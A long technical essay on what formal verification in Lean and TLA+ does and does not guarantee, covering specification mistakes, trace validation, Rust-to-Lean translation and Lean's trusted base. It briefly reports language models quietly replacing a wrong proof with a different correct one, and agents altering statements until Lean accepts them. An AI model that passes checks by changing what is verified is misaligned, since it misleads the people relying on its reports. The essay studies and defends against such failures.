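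In one of the examples, p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so m does not exist. A natural Lean translation defines m with the library function `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. For the empty set it returns 0, by the same convention that makes 1/0 = 0. So m is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the remark about r. This kind of error could do real damage in software. If a specification requires a memory allocator to return `sInf` of the set of free slots, an allocator that hands out slot 0 when every slot is in use satisfies the specification.

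The examples that drew the most attention concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that AI agents had found a case in which the equations break down, with a proof checked in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the paper meant for human readers. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

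They agree that the Lean code shows the result is correct, but object that it does not show the paper's argument is correct. In a smaller experiment, they gave a language model a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean check passed even though the original argument was wrong.

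Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, accepts these mismatches and finds them unsurprising. He read the 166-page paper twice and thought its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in several places, and he concludes that mathematicians should validate the Lean code instead. He goes further than Bastounis and colleagues in warning that a conceptual error in any one of more than 423,500 lines would destroy the proof, but this is true only of the lines that define the terms in the final statement. A badly chosen lemma elsewhere can make a proof longer or stop it from working, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem if the kernel is sound. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, also counts the Navier–Stokes result among the theorems that have a formal proof.

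For software, a mismatch between two proofs hardly matters, because few users want to read a proof that their sorting function works. They need the theorem to be the right one, and the evidence that language models can state it correctly is mixed. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had language models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. With an agent built on GPT-5.2, 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% also passed two checks by language models for faithfulness to the original. Human reviewers looked at all 67 translations that compiled but failed these checks, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. An agent that revises a statement until Lean accepts it may change the statement's meaning. Many more statements compiled when the agent could see Lean's error messages, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that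 failed the checks for faithfulness.

Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. It rejected 54 of the two newer models' translations that compiled, but a closer review found only four of these wrong. Language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, carried out that review, though Zhang and colleagues first tested the procedure against human judgements.

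These were single statements about standard topics, for which Mathlib has most of the definitions. Whole books are harder to translate faithfully. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with language models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. One Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported 56% of the statements as done, and could not find one without a fatal error.

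### Checking the specification

The most direct remedy is to read the statement and every definition it depends on. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if AI writes all of it, since a certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means". A reader can skip the proofs, which are usually by far the longest part. For `isort`, that leaves two short definitions and two more from the library to read. But readers can still overlook errors, especially in definitions that look familiar, and even in statements as short as the one-line false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

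It therefore helps to prove some simple facts that should follow if the definitions are right, often called sanity lemmas:

```lean
example : Ordered [1, 2, 2] := by decide
example : ¬ Ordered [2, 1] := by decide

theorem correct_unique (f g : List Nat → List Nat)
    (hf : Correct f) (hg : Correct g) : f = g
```

The second line would fail if someone had redefined `≤` to be always true. The theorem, given here without its proof, is more informative. If f and g both satisfy `Correct`, their outputs for any list are ordered permutations of that list, so the outputs are equal. `Correct` therefore allows only one output for each list. Since `isort` satisfies it, anyone can run `isort` to find out what the specification requires for a given list. A compressor's specification should not be this restrictive, because many different outputs are acceptable.

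In TLA+, the most useful sanity check is often to test a property that should fail. If the programmer uses TLC to check that no thread is ever locked, TLC should find a two-step counterexample in which A begins trying and then takes the lock. If TLC reports success, the specification has a mistake, such as the mistyped "trying".

One can also test a specification as one would test a program, by giving it good and bad outputs. These are the results for the input `[3, 1, 2]`:

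| Output | Ordered | Ordered, same length | `Correct` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| `[]` | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| `[0, 0, 0]` | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The good output alone would not distinguish the three specifications. The bad outputs do, but someone has to think of them.

Mutation produces bad cases by making small changes to the system, either automatically or by hand. The check should then fail. If we delete the condition that only a locked thread may release the lock, TLC finds a violation of mutual exclusion after five steps: A takes the lock, B frees it without holding it, and B then takes it too. If we change `Acquire` so that it always sends the thread to "spinning", mutual exclusion still holds. This mutant survives because the specification lacks a liveness property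 such as `NoStarvation`. Some survivors are harmless because the change doesn't affect the system's behaviour, and a person has to identify them.

Mutation works better with TLC than with Lean proofs. TLC checks the changed model again and reports whether its properties still hold. In Lean, almost any change to a program breaks its proof, even when the theorem is still true, so a broken proof shows little about the specification.

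Someone else can also write the statement independently. Rute proposed an official tool that would take a trusted reference statement and check that an untrusted proof establishes exactly that statement. This would catch the redefined plus sign, because the reference uses ordinary addition. It wouldn't help if the reference were wrong, so he recommends testing and inspecting the reference extensively.

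If two people write specifications separately, they can try to prove in Lean that the specifications are equivalent. A failed attempt may expose a misunderstanding, or may just mean that the proof is hard. Zhang and colleagues tried this automatically on 183 pairs of translations that their checks had accepted, and found proofs for 113, leaving 70 undecided. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specifications are correct when language models write both, since different models tend to make similar mistakes.

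*KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes software that compares each Lean statement with the original paper before proving it, and records a fingerprint of the statement so that nobody can change it unnoticed. The software also lists any unproved input as a named assumption. In tests on three published statistics papers with known errors, it found the error in all three. Without this procedure, the same language model reported proofs of some statements that were narrower than those in the papers. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes software that stops and asks the author when a statement has more than one reading.

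For most programs, I would start with the deliberately failing checks and the bad outputs, which take minutes and catch the crudest errors, and then read the definitions closely. Equivalence proofs and separate authors make sense where a wrong specification would have serious consequences. None of these methods will supply a requirement that nobody thought of. If nobody realizes that a sorting function should keep records with equal keys in their original order, the specification will omit that requirement and every check will pass.

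## Whether the verified text is the program that runs

A theorem with exactly the right statement is still a theorem about a formal text, whereas Asterinas runs machine code compiled from Rust. Cheng and colleagues print a simplified version of the Rust beside their TLA+ model. The important part is roughly this:

```rust
fn acquire_lock(&self) {
    while !self.try_acquire_lock() {}
}
fn try_acquire_lock(&self) -> bool {
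    self.lock.compare_exchange(false, true).is_ok()
}
fn release_lock(&self) { self.lock.store(false); }
```

The call to `compare_exchange` is the indivisible step that `Acquire` describes in the TLA+ specification. The two texts look alike, but in full Rust these operations take further arguments that restrict how the compiler and the processor may reorder nearby memory accesses. With the weakest setting, still only one thread at a time would hold the lock, but that thread might read an outdated version of the list that the lock protects. The TLA+ model includes neither the list nor reordering, so TLC would pass it whatever setting the programmer chose.

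### Refinement

A detailed system refines an abstract one if the abstract system allows every behaviour of the detailed one. Comparing them requires a mapping that computes the abstract variables from each detailed state. For the lock, `flag` is the value of `self.lock`, and `pc[t]` depends on how far thread t has got in the code. Refinement then means B_impl ⊆ B_spec, where B_impl is the set of the program's behaviours after this mapping and B_spec is the set of behaviours the specification allows. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) uses this definition.

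In TLA+, refinement is an implication between two formulas. The implication can hold here because most of the processor's instructions map to stuttering steps, which the specification allows.

The lock with the split test-and-set is not a refinement of the spinlock. If we map its extra position, "entering", to "trying", then in the last step of the failing behaviour B goes from "trying" to "locked" while the flag is already taken, and no action of the spinlock allows that.

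A program that refines a specification has every property that the specification guarantees, but it need not do everything that the specification allows. For example, a program in which no thread ever asks for the lock refines `Spec`, because `Spec` has no fairness conditions.

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes proving refinement all the way from a high-level design to a running program as daunting, partly because ordinary programming languages do not let the programmer control which groups of operations happen indivisibly. It recommends comparing recorded runs of the program with the specification instead.

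### Trace validation

Their method, trace validation, has four steps:

1. Add log statements to the program wherever it completes something that counts as one step in the specification, such as sending a message or taking a lock.
2. Run the program and merge the logs of all its processes into one file, in order of time.
3. Write a trace specification, which restricts each action of the original specification to steps that match the next line of the file.
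4. Run TLC to find out whether some behaviour of the specification matches the whole file.

For the spinlock, one action of the trace specification could look like this, with `line` as a new variable that counts lines and `Threads` set to `{"A", "B"}` to match the names in the log:

```tla
TraceAcquire(t) ==
  /\ line <= Len(Trace)
  /\ Trace[line].event = "Acquire"
  /\ Trace[line].thread = t
  /\ Acquire(t)
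  /\ flag' = Trace[line].flag
  /\ line' = line + 1
```

Suppose the faulty lock produces this log:

| Line | Event | Thread | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `StartLock` | A | free |
| 2 | `StartLock` | B | free |
| 3 | `Acquire` | A | taken |
| 4 | `Acquire` | B | taken |
| 5 | `Unlock` | B | free |

TLC can match the first four lines but not the fifth. Line 4 fits because a thread that finds the flag taken starts spinning and leaves the flag unchanged. A spinning thread cannot release the lock, so line 5 doesn't fit. No single behaviour explains the failure, so TLC has no counterexample to print. It can still display the longest partial match, and the programmer can start looking there.

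Both threads already held the lock at line 4. If the recording had stopped there, TLC would have accepted the trace, because the log does not include the threads' positions and would also fit a behaviour in which B is spinning. Validation succeeds if the specification allows at least one behaviour that fits the log. Many behaviours usually fit, since unrecorded values could be anything. Requiring the specification to allow all of them would be too strict, because most of them never happened.

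Recording less also makes the search harder. For a protocol in which 16 databases agree on whether to commit a transaction, TLC examined 91 states when the log contained everything. When the log contained only event names, a breadth-first search did not finish within an hour, and a depth-first search needed 557,000 states. Still, trace validation with only event names took less than a minute to detect a serious error in one version of this protocol. The coordinator counted "prepared" messages without checking who had sent them, so a database that sent its message twice could cause a premature commit.

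### Why a passing trace is not a proof

A trace covers one run, as a test does, so the faulty lock passes if the bad order of steps does not occur in that run. Logging can also change the timing and make the bad order less likely.

The result also depends on the specification. *OmniLink* (2026), which describes a trace validation tool for concurrent programs, notes that an imprecise model accepts a wide range of traces, including faulty ones. The tool's developers therefore prefer a precise but wrong model to a permissive one, because validation against the wrong model fails and prompts an investigation. They also warn that a program with broken synchronisation may happen to behave correctly while the tool is recording.

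A trace can fail even when the program has no bug. Cirstea and colleagues found discrepancies in every system they tried, but some came from an overly strict specification. In one case, the program let a machine send itself a message, which the specification did not allow. Others came from steps of different sizes, for instance when the program did in one step what the specification did in two.

### What trace validation found at Microsoft

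*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes the verification of CCF, a framework of about 63,000 lines of C++ that runs a tamper-proof ledger service in Microsoft's cloud. CCF's consensus protocol started as Raft, but the developers had changed it so much that existing proofs about Raft no longer applied.

The team added 15 log statements to the code, which took about a day. A test driver ran the machines' code in a controlled order with a single clock, and could drop or delay messages. Getting most of the traces to match took about two engineer-months, partly because TLC needed new features.

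Howard and colleagues list six serious bugs in the consensus protocol, five that threatened safety and one that threatened liveness. Trace validation did not find all of them. An exhaustive TLC search, which took 48 hours on a 128-core machine, found the first, and the team noticed another while comparing the code with the specification by hand.

Finding the third bug took both traces and TLC. A leader keeps a number for each follower, recording how much of the log the follower has. In the specification, this number stayed the same after a negative reply. Traces showed that it could decrease in the real program, but not that the decrease was dangerous. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code. TLC then generated random behaviours of the corrected specification and found one with 34 states in which the leader wrongly treated entries as committed. A test written from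 this behaviour confirmed that the C++ program had the same fault.

Existing tests had already triggered a fourth bug, in which a follower could delete committed entries, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. The traces from those tests failed validation. The team fixed all six bugs before they affected any users, and trace validation now runs automatically as the code changes. Production builds omit the log statements, so the program that passes validation differs slightly from the one customers use.

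The method failed at MongoDB, a database company. Davis and a colleague spent ten weeks on it in 2020, but their traces never matched the specification. In the specification, the old leader stepped down at the same instant as the new one took over, whereas the real servers did this in two steps. They also needed a month to find a way to record a consistent snapshot of a multithreaded program. Davis concludes that they should have made the specification more realistic first, and that events such as network messages are much easier to log than internal state.

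Another colleague instead generated tests from a specification of how MongoDB's mobile product, since discontinued, merged conflicting edits to an array. For three participants who each make one edit, TLC found 4,913 behaviours, and a program turned each into a test of the C++ code. These tests covered every branch of the merging code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests. They check that the C++ code can do what the specification allows, which is the converse of refinement. They don't rule out that the code also does things the specification doesn't allow.

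*Specula* (2026) reduces the labour by extracting TLA+ models from code automatically and using trace validation to correct them. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) extends the method to live clusters by checking their stream of audit events in batches.

### Programs written in Lean

The gap between the verified text and the running program is smallest when the program is written in Lean. `isort_correct` is a theorem about `isort`, and the compiler starts from the same definition of `isort`, so nobody has to copy or translate the program by hand. The theorem does not cover the translation to C, the C compiler, or Lean's runtime, which allocates memory and reads files. Compiled code can also differ from its definition because Lean's library uses faster replacements for some functions. One such mismatch, which cmlsharp (2025) reported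 on the Lean forum, allowed a tactic that runs compiled code to prove a false statement.

The main drawback is slow execution. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format written in Lean, with proofs that replace some of the usual runtime checks on array reads. The decompressor is ten times slower than the standard command-line tool.

### Rust translated into Lean

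A tool called Aeneas can translate existing Rust code into Lean. A companion tool, Charon, first extracts the Rust compiler's intermediate form of the program. Aeneas then turns it into Lean functions that use no pointers or mutable memory. This is possible because Rust's type system ensures that while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can access it. A function that changes its argument in place can therefore become one that returns the new value.

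Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, illustrate this with a function that replaces x by its remainder after division by 3329. With slightly different names, the Rust is

```rust
const Q: u64 = 3329;
const R: u64 = 1_290_168;   // 2^32 / Q, rounded up

fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let k = (*x * R) >> 32;
    *x = *x - k * Q;
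}
```

and Aeneas turns it into

```lean
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let y ← x * R
  let k ← y >>> 32#i32
  let z ← k * Q
  x - z
```

Multiplying by R and dropping the last 32 bits is a fast way to divide by Q. For x = 5000, k is 1 and the result is 1671. The type `Result` has three cases: a normal result, a panic (Rust's controlled stop after an error), and a computation that never ends. Any step that would overflow gives a panic.

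According to the theorem about `reduce`, the function succeeds and returns the remainder if x is less than 2Q. Some such condition is necessary because, for x = 2,173,836, k is one too large and the subtraction would go below zero. Rust programs normally stop on such an error in test builds but continue with a wrong number in release builds. The theorem rules out the error for x below 2Q, so it covers both kinds of build.

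Ho and colleagues used this method to verify 16,700 lines of Rust in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Some of the code was already deployed and some was experimental, and they found minor flaws while verifying it. By their account, the theorems assume that the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas work correctly, and that the descriptions of library functions Aeneas cannot translate are correct. The code also uses special processor instructions, for which the team wrote 122 models in Rust and 11 axioms in Lean, based on the manufacturers' manuals. They tested the models against real processors.

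Aeneas supports only part of Rust. It has limited support for code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks, and none for raw pointers or concurrency. It therefore cannot translate the Asterinas spinlock, which is only useful in concurrent code. Someone would have to write a Lean model of the lock by hand.

Translation errors are a realistic concern. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) mentions an independent analysis of Hax, another translator, which found that its output differs in meaning from the original for certain patterns of Rust code. One way to detect such errors is to run the Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs and compare the results. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a project that does this and treats the tests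 and the proofs as separate evidence. The theorems hold for the Lean program even if the translation is wrong, and only the tests support the claim that the Rust program behaves the same way.

### Models written by hand

A hand-written model can cover any language, but its accuracy depends on the person who wrote it. That accuracy matters much more for proofs than for finding bugs. Yamashita (2026), in *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, modelled small pieces of Clojure's integer arithmetic and used `bv_decide` to search for counterexamples.

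One piece computes where the next block of 32 elements starts. It adds 32 to the current position and then applies a mask meant to clear the lowest five bits. But the mask also clears bit 16 and all higher bits, so the block after the one at 65,504 is computed to start at 0 instead of 65,536. In the real program, dropping the first element of such a vector and summing the rest never finishes if the vector has 65,505 or more elements. The bug had been there since 2010. Yamashita found 17 unreported bugs in all, many of them without Lean, by running random operations on Clojure's and Java's data structures and comparing the results.

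Yamashita ran each of Lean's counterexamples in the real program. If the model had been wrong, the program would have behaved correctly on those inputs, which would have exposed the mistake. A proof about a wrong model can't be checked this way, because there is no particular input to try.

### Two parsers from the Linux kernel

In August 2026 the company Runtime Verification published two attempts to verify parts of the Linux kernel. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes work on Binder, which Android apps use to communicate with system services. Binder's driver, now rewritten in Rust, must interpret bytes that any app can send. The driver's maintainer named two properties worth proving: the code never panics on any input, and it cleans up exactly the objects it has translated.

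Charon extracted the code without changes to the parsing logic, but Aeneas produced nothing for its core because the code relies on a union, which Aeneas does not support. A union is a block of memory that the program can read as several different types. The team replaced it with a 40-byte array and functions that read from fixed positions in the array. Compile-time checks ensure that the positions and sizes match the kernel's own data structures.

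For the modified code, they proved that every input produces either a valid object or an error code and never causes a panic. The theorem uses one axiom, about a function that returns the size of a type. It covers only the part of Binder that interprets incoming objects, and the maintainer's second property remains unproved.

The other target was a C parser for data from USB cameras. Attackers had exploited one of its past bugs to unlock phones. The team copied the parser out of the Linux kernel, rewrote it in Rust, and compared the two versions on automatically generated inputs (Klaus 2026, *Hardening Linux's C Code*). After one correction to the Rust version, the outputs agreed in all 54,019 runs.

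Before that, a mismatch had appeared because the team compiled the C without an option that the kernel uses. The option determines what happens when a signed integer overflows, so the same C text was in effect two different programs. With the kernel's option, both versions gave the same wrong number. The parser computes the size of a video frame as bits per pixel × width × height ÷ 8, and the product can exceed 32 bits. For 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels, the product is exactly 2^32, which wraps around to 0, so the computed size is 0 instead of 512 megabytes. Comparing two versions cannot expose an error that both share, and this one was found only because someone looked at the value. Klaus found no way to use it to corrupt memory, and someone else had reported it ten days earlier.

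Aeneas translated the Rust version without difficulty. The team proved that the Rust parser has no undefined behaviour and that its first pass never counts fewer items than the second pass writes. The exploited bug was such an undercount. The team had not finished proving that the parser never panics on well-formed input. Testing connects the C to the Rust, and an unverified translator connects the Rust to Lean, so the proofs directly cover only the Lean translation.

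### A verified compression library

The library lean-zip is written in Lean, so it avoids translation from another language. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved theorems about it, and de Moura (2026) presented the result in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* It compresses and decompresses data in the format of zlib, a widely used C library. With shorter names, its main theorem is

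```lean
theorem roundTrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June contain a later version, in which the user chooses the size limit.

The theorem covers only data that `compress` has produced. It guarantees nothing about damaged or malicious files, which a decompressor must handle too. It also doesn't cover running time, memory use, compression ratio or the code that reads ZIP archives.

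Kiran Gopinathan then had an agent built on the language model Claude attack the library, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not see that the code was verified and give up. He also removed the library's optional links to the C version of zlib.

The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory fault in the Lean code of lean-zip, but they found four inputs that caused crashes, and these revealed two bugs outside the verified part.

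One was in Lean's runtime, which requests n + 24 bytes of memory to create an array of n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It computed this sum in 64 bits, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but allowed a file operation to write up to 2^64 − 1 bytes there. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by declaring an enormous size for its contents. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and any program that let outsiders choose how much to read was at risk. The developers fixed it in version 4.28.1, released on April 14, 2026. The operation now gives an out-of-memory error, and the developers added overflow checks to related code.

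The other bug was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which tries to reserve as much memory as a ZIP file declares it needs, without comparing that number to the size of the file. Another 156-byte file, which declares a size of several exabytes, therefore crashes the program. An attacker could use this to stop the program from serving other users (a denial of service). The parser was written in Lean, but nobody had stated any theorems about it. A theorem about its memory use could have exposed the problem.

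Lean's ordinary rules prevent most memory faults in any Lean program, verified or not, so the round-trip theorem does not deserve all the credit for the fuzzing result. The agent attributed the library's safety to the type system. The result is still impressive next to the C library's record. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists, among zlib's security fixes, one for a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

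### The remaining assumptions

Even with a correct specification and a complete proof, what happens on a real machine depends on several things that the theorems above do not cover:

| What the theorem leaves out | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Compiler | It removes an instruction that erases a secret key, because the program never reads that memory again. |
| Runtime and libraries | A memory request overflows, as in Lean's runtime. |
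| Operating system | It reports that data is safely on disk when it is not. |
| Hardware | A bit in memory flips, or an instruction does not do what the manual describes. |
| Timing | The right answer arrives too late to be useful. |
| Side channels | The time or power that a computation takes reveals a secret. |
| Calling code | Another part of the program calls `reduce` with a number that is too large. |

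Side channels are a particular problem for cryptography because a program can always return the right answer and still leak a key. For example, a function that compares two passwords letter by letter and stops at the first difference takes slightly longer when more letters are right, so an attacker can guess one letter at a time. SymCrypt's developers wrote its Rust code in a style meant to avoid such timing differences, but Ho and colleagues did not prove that the code avoids them. Microsoft separately tests the compiled program for leaks.

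Engineers can prove some of these assumptions instead of trusting them, but this takes extra work. ImperialViolet describes an attempt to avoid trusting the compiler by proving that hand-optimised machine instructions compute the same results as Lean functions, using Amazon Web Services' formal description of ARM processors. This worked for tiny functions, which a Lean program could then call, but neither the author nor several language models could extend it to larger ones.

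## What must be trusted in a Lean proof

Someone who only wants to know whether `isort_correct` is true does not need to trust the compiler that turns `isort` into machine code. The theorem is about the definition of `isort`, and the kernel checks the proof without compiling anything. Other things still have to work. Everything that must work correctly for a verified claim to hold is its trusted computing base, and for a Lean theorem it has five layers:

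| Layer | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Logic | The rules of Lean's type theory do not lead to false conclusions. |
| Axioms | Every statement that the proof assumes without proof is true. |
| Kernel | The program that checks proofs follows the rules. |
| Compiler and machine | The C++ compiler translated the kernel correctly, and the operating system and processor run it correctly. |
| Statement | The theorem means what its reader thinks it means. |

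The table condenses a list that *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces from Mario Carneiro, who has studied Lean's logic in detail. Trusting the kernel also means trusting a library for large integers. The kernel needs this library for its built-in operations on natural numbers, which it has because calculating with large numbers from the definition alone would take far too long.

Tactics are not in the table, because the kernel checks every term they produce. For example, Aesop, a library that searches for proofs, defines one of its internal data structures in a way that Lean's logic forbids, so that structure is marked `unsafe`. The kernel can still check the proofs Aesop finds, because they don't mention the structure. A language model that writes proofs is also outside the trusted base, because the kernel checks its proofs regardless of how the model found them.

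The elaborator must be partly trusted. If it mistranslates a proof, the kernel will normally reject the result. But if it translates a statement in a way the reader doesn't expect, as with the redefined plus sign, the kernel checks a different theorem from the one the reader has in mind.

### The logic

Gödel proved that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians therefore compare Lean's logic with a theory that people have studied for longer, usually ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

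In 2019 Carneiro, building on Benjamin Werner's 1997 work, showed how to read every type in Lean as a set. `Nat` becomes the set of natural numbers, and a function type becomes a set of functions. A statement becomes a set with one element if it is true and the empty set if it is false. If Lean's rules give a term a certain type, the object the term stands for belongs to that type's set. A proof of `False` would therefore be an element of the empty set, so no such proof can exist.

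Carneiro proved that Lean's type theory is consistent if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. The cardinals are needed because types have types too. `Nat` has type `Type`, which has type `Type 1`, and so on without end. Each level from `Type` up needs a set so large that building new sets from its members in the usual ways, such as collecting all subsets of one, never leads outside it. The size of such a set is called an inaccessible cardinal. ZFC cannot prove that any exist, if it is consistent, so they have to be assumed. Set theorists generally consider this a mild addition to ZFC. Any single Lean proof uses only finitely many levels, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

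For some theorems, the consistency of Lean's logic is enough to guarantee that what it proves is true. If Lean could prove that `isort` sorts every list when it actually failed on one, Lean could also prove the failure by running `isort` on that list, and the two proofs would contradict each other. But a consistent logic can still prove that something exists when it doesn't. For example, it could prove that a program eventually stops when the program actually runs forever. No calculation would expose the error, because after any number of steps the program might still stop later.

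Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give an example of such a logic, which is ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, even though its extra axiom is false. They then ask what we should conclude if someone proved this in Lean:

```lean
∀ a : Nat, ∃ b : Nat, ∀ c d : Nat,
  (c + 2) * (d + 2) ≠ a + b ∧
  (c + 2) * (d + 2) ≠ a + b + 2
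```

This is the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every number a, there are two primes that differ by two and are both at least a. Someone who accepts ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can conclude that Lean is consistent, but Lean's consistency does not imply that the conjecture is true.

Bresolin and Mamino prove that such a person should accept the conjecture as well. They show that Lean's type theory proves a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals does. The proof from Lean to set theory uses Carneiro's reading of types as sets, and the proof from set theory to Lean uses Werner's models of set theory inside type theory. Both mainly involve showing that the numbers in the model behave like ordinary numbers, so that the statement keeps its meaning. They checked the direction from set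 theory to Lean in Lean itself, but the direction from Lean to set theory, which matters more for trusting Lean, has so far been proved only on paper.

The result applies to termination and liveness as well as to sorting, because one can encode lists, files and programs as numbers, and an infinite behaviour as a set of numbers. It does not cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, but this hardly matters for software.

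These theorems are about a mathematical description of Lean's logic, which differs slightly from what the kernel implements. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that the 2019 proof no longer applies directly, because Lean 4 added features such as nested inductive types. (An inductive type, such as `Position` in the spinlock, is defined by listing the ways to construct its elements.) He also found an error in a lemma he had used in 2019 to prove another theorem, that any two types of the same term are equal, so that theorem is now a conjecture. The consistency proof doesn't need it, but a proof that the kernel program is correct needs some form of it.

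### The axioms

Lean has three standard axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives in essentially this form:

```lean
propext {p q : Prop} : (p ↔ q) → p = q

Quot.sound {T : Sort u} {rel : T → T → Prop} {x y : T} :
  rel x y → Quot.mk rel x = Quot.mk rel y

Classical.choice {T : Sort u} : Nonempty T → T
```

`propext` makes two statements equal if they imply each other. `Quot.sound` lets a user define a type in which related things are equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` gives an element of any type that has one, but no way to compute it, so Lean won't compile a function that uses choice to produce data. Proofs may use it freely. Choice also implies that every statement is either true or false. Carneiro's consistency result covers all three axioms.

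Lean implements `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, with another axiom, `sorryAx`, which has every type and so proves every statement. If a programmer replaces the 27-line proof of `ins_ordered` with `sorry`, Lean displays a warning at that lemma but not at `isort_correct`, whose proof uses the lemma and is now incomplete.

Users can also declare their own axioms, as Microsoft's team did for processor instructions in the SymCrypt proofs. Lean can't check whether such an axiom is true, and a false one may look reasonable. The reference manual gives the example of a principle that many functional programmers rely on but that fails in Lean. According to this principle, a function that works on lists of any type can't examine the elements and can only rearrange, repeat or drop them, so changing every element before applying the function gives the same result as changing them afterwards.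 In Lean, however, the axiom of choice makes it possible to define a function that returns the empty list if the elements have type `Nat` and otherwise returns its input unchanged. If we take a non-empty list of some other type and replace every element with 42 before applying this function, the result is the empty list, but if we replace them afterwards, it is a list of 42s. Adding the principle as an axiom therefore makes it possible to prove `False`, and from `False` any other statement.

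### Proof by running compiled code

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. The tactic `decide` has Lean evaluate a statement by its logical rules, which is slow for large calculations. The tactic `native_decide` runs the calculation as an ordinary program instead:

```lean
theorem bigSum : (List.range 1001).sum = 500500 := by
  native_decide
```

If the program's answer is "true", the tactic adds an axiom asserting this result, and the kernel checks the rest of the proof. Lean has worked this way since version 4.29. Before that, the kernel itself called the compiled code, and all such proofs shared one general axiom (Breitner 2026, *Heads up*).

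A proof that uses `native_decide` depends on Lean's compiler and on the faster versions that Lean's library substitutes for some functions in compiled code. Each substitution amounts to an unproved claim that the two versions always agree, and any imported library can add more substitutions. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, therefore says that using the tactic means trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Mathlib bans `native_decide`, as Carneiro notes in a shorter paper also called *Lean4Lean*.

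The two kinds of evaluation have given different results several times. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reported that the largest 64-bit number was 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 in the kernel and 1 in compiled code. In the case cmlsharp reported, a program added up the array 1, 2, 3 with a stopping point past its end. The result was 6 by the logical definition and 0 in compiled code. Lean's developers fixed this within hours, but a user then found, with the help of Claude Code, that the corrected version could crash.

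In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, turned a disagreement of this kind into an apparent proof of the theorem. It had found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A low-level library function extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, its logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The apparent proof has three steps:

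1. Ordinary evaluation proves that the piece is empty.
2. `native_decide` proves that the same piece is "a truly marvelous proof".
3. The empty string therefore equals a non-empty one. This is a contradiction, so Fermat's Last Theorem follows, as would any other statement.

Lean's editor displayed the theorem as proved, although the proof relied on a false axiom that `native_decide` had added. The kernel made no mistake, because the theorem does follow from that axiom. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) calls something a soundness bug in Lean only if the kernel accepts a proof of `False` that uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. The string fault doesn't meet this definition, but it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and was also a memory-safety problem for ordinary programs. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the fault was reported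 and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

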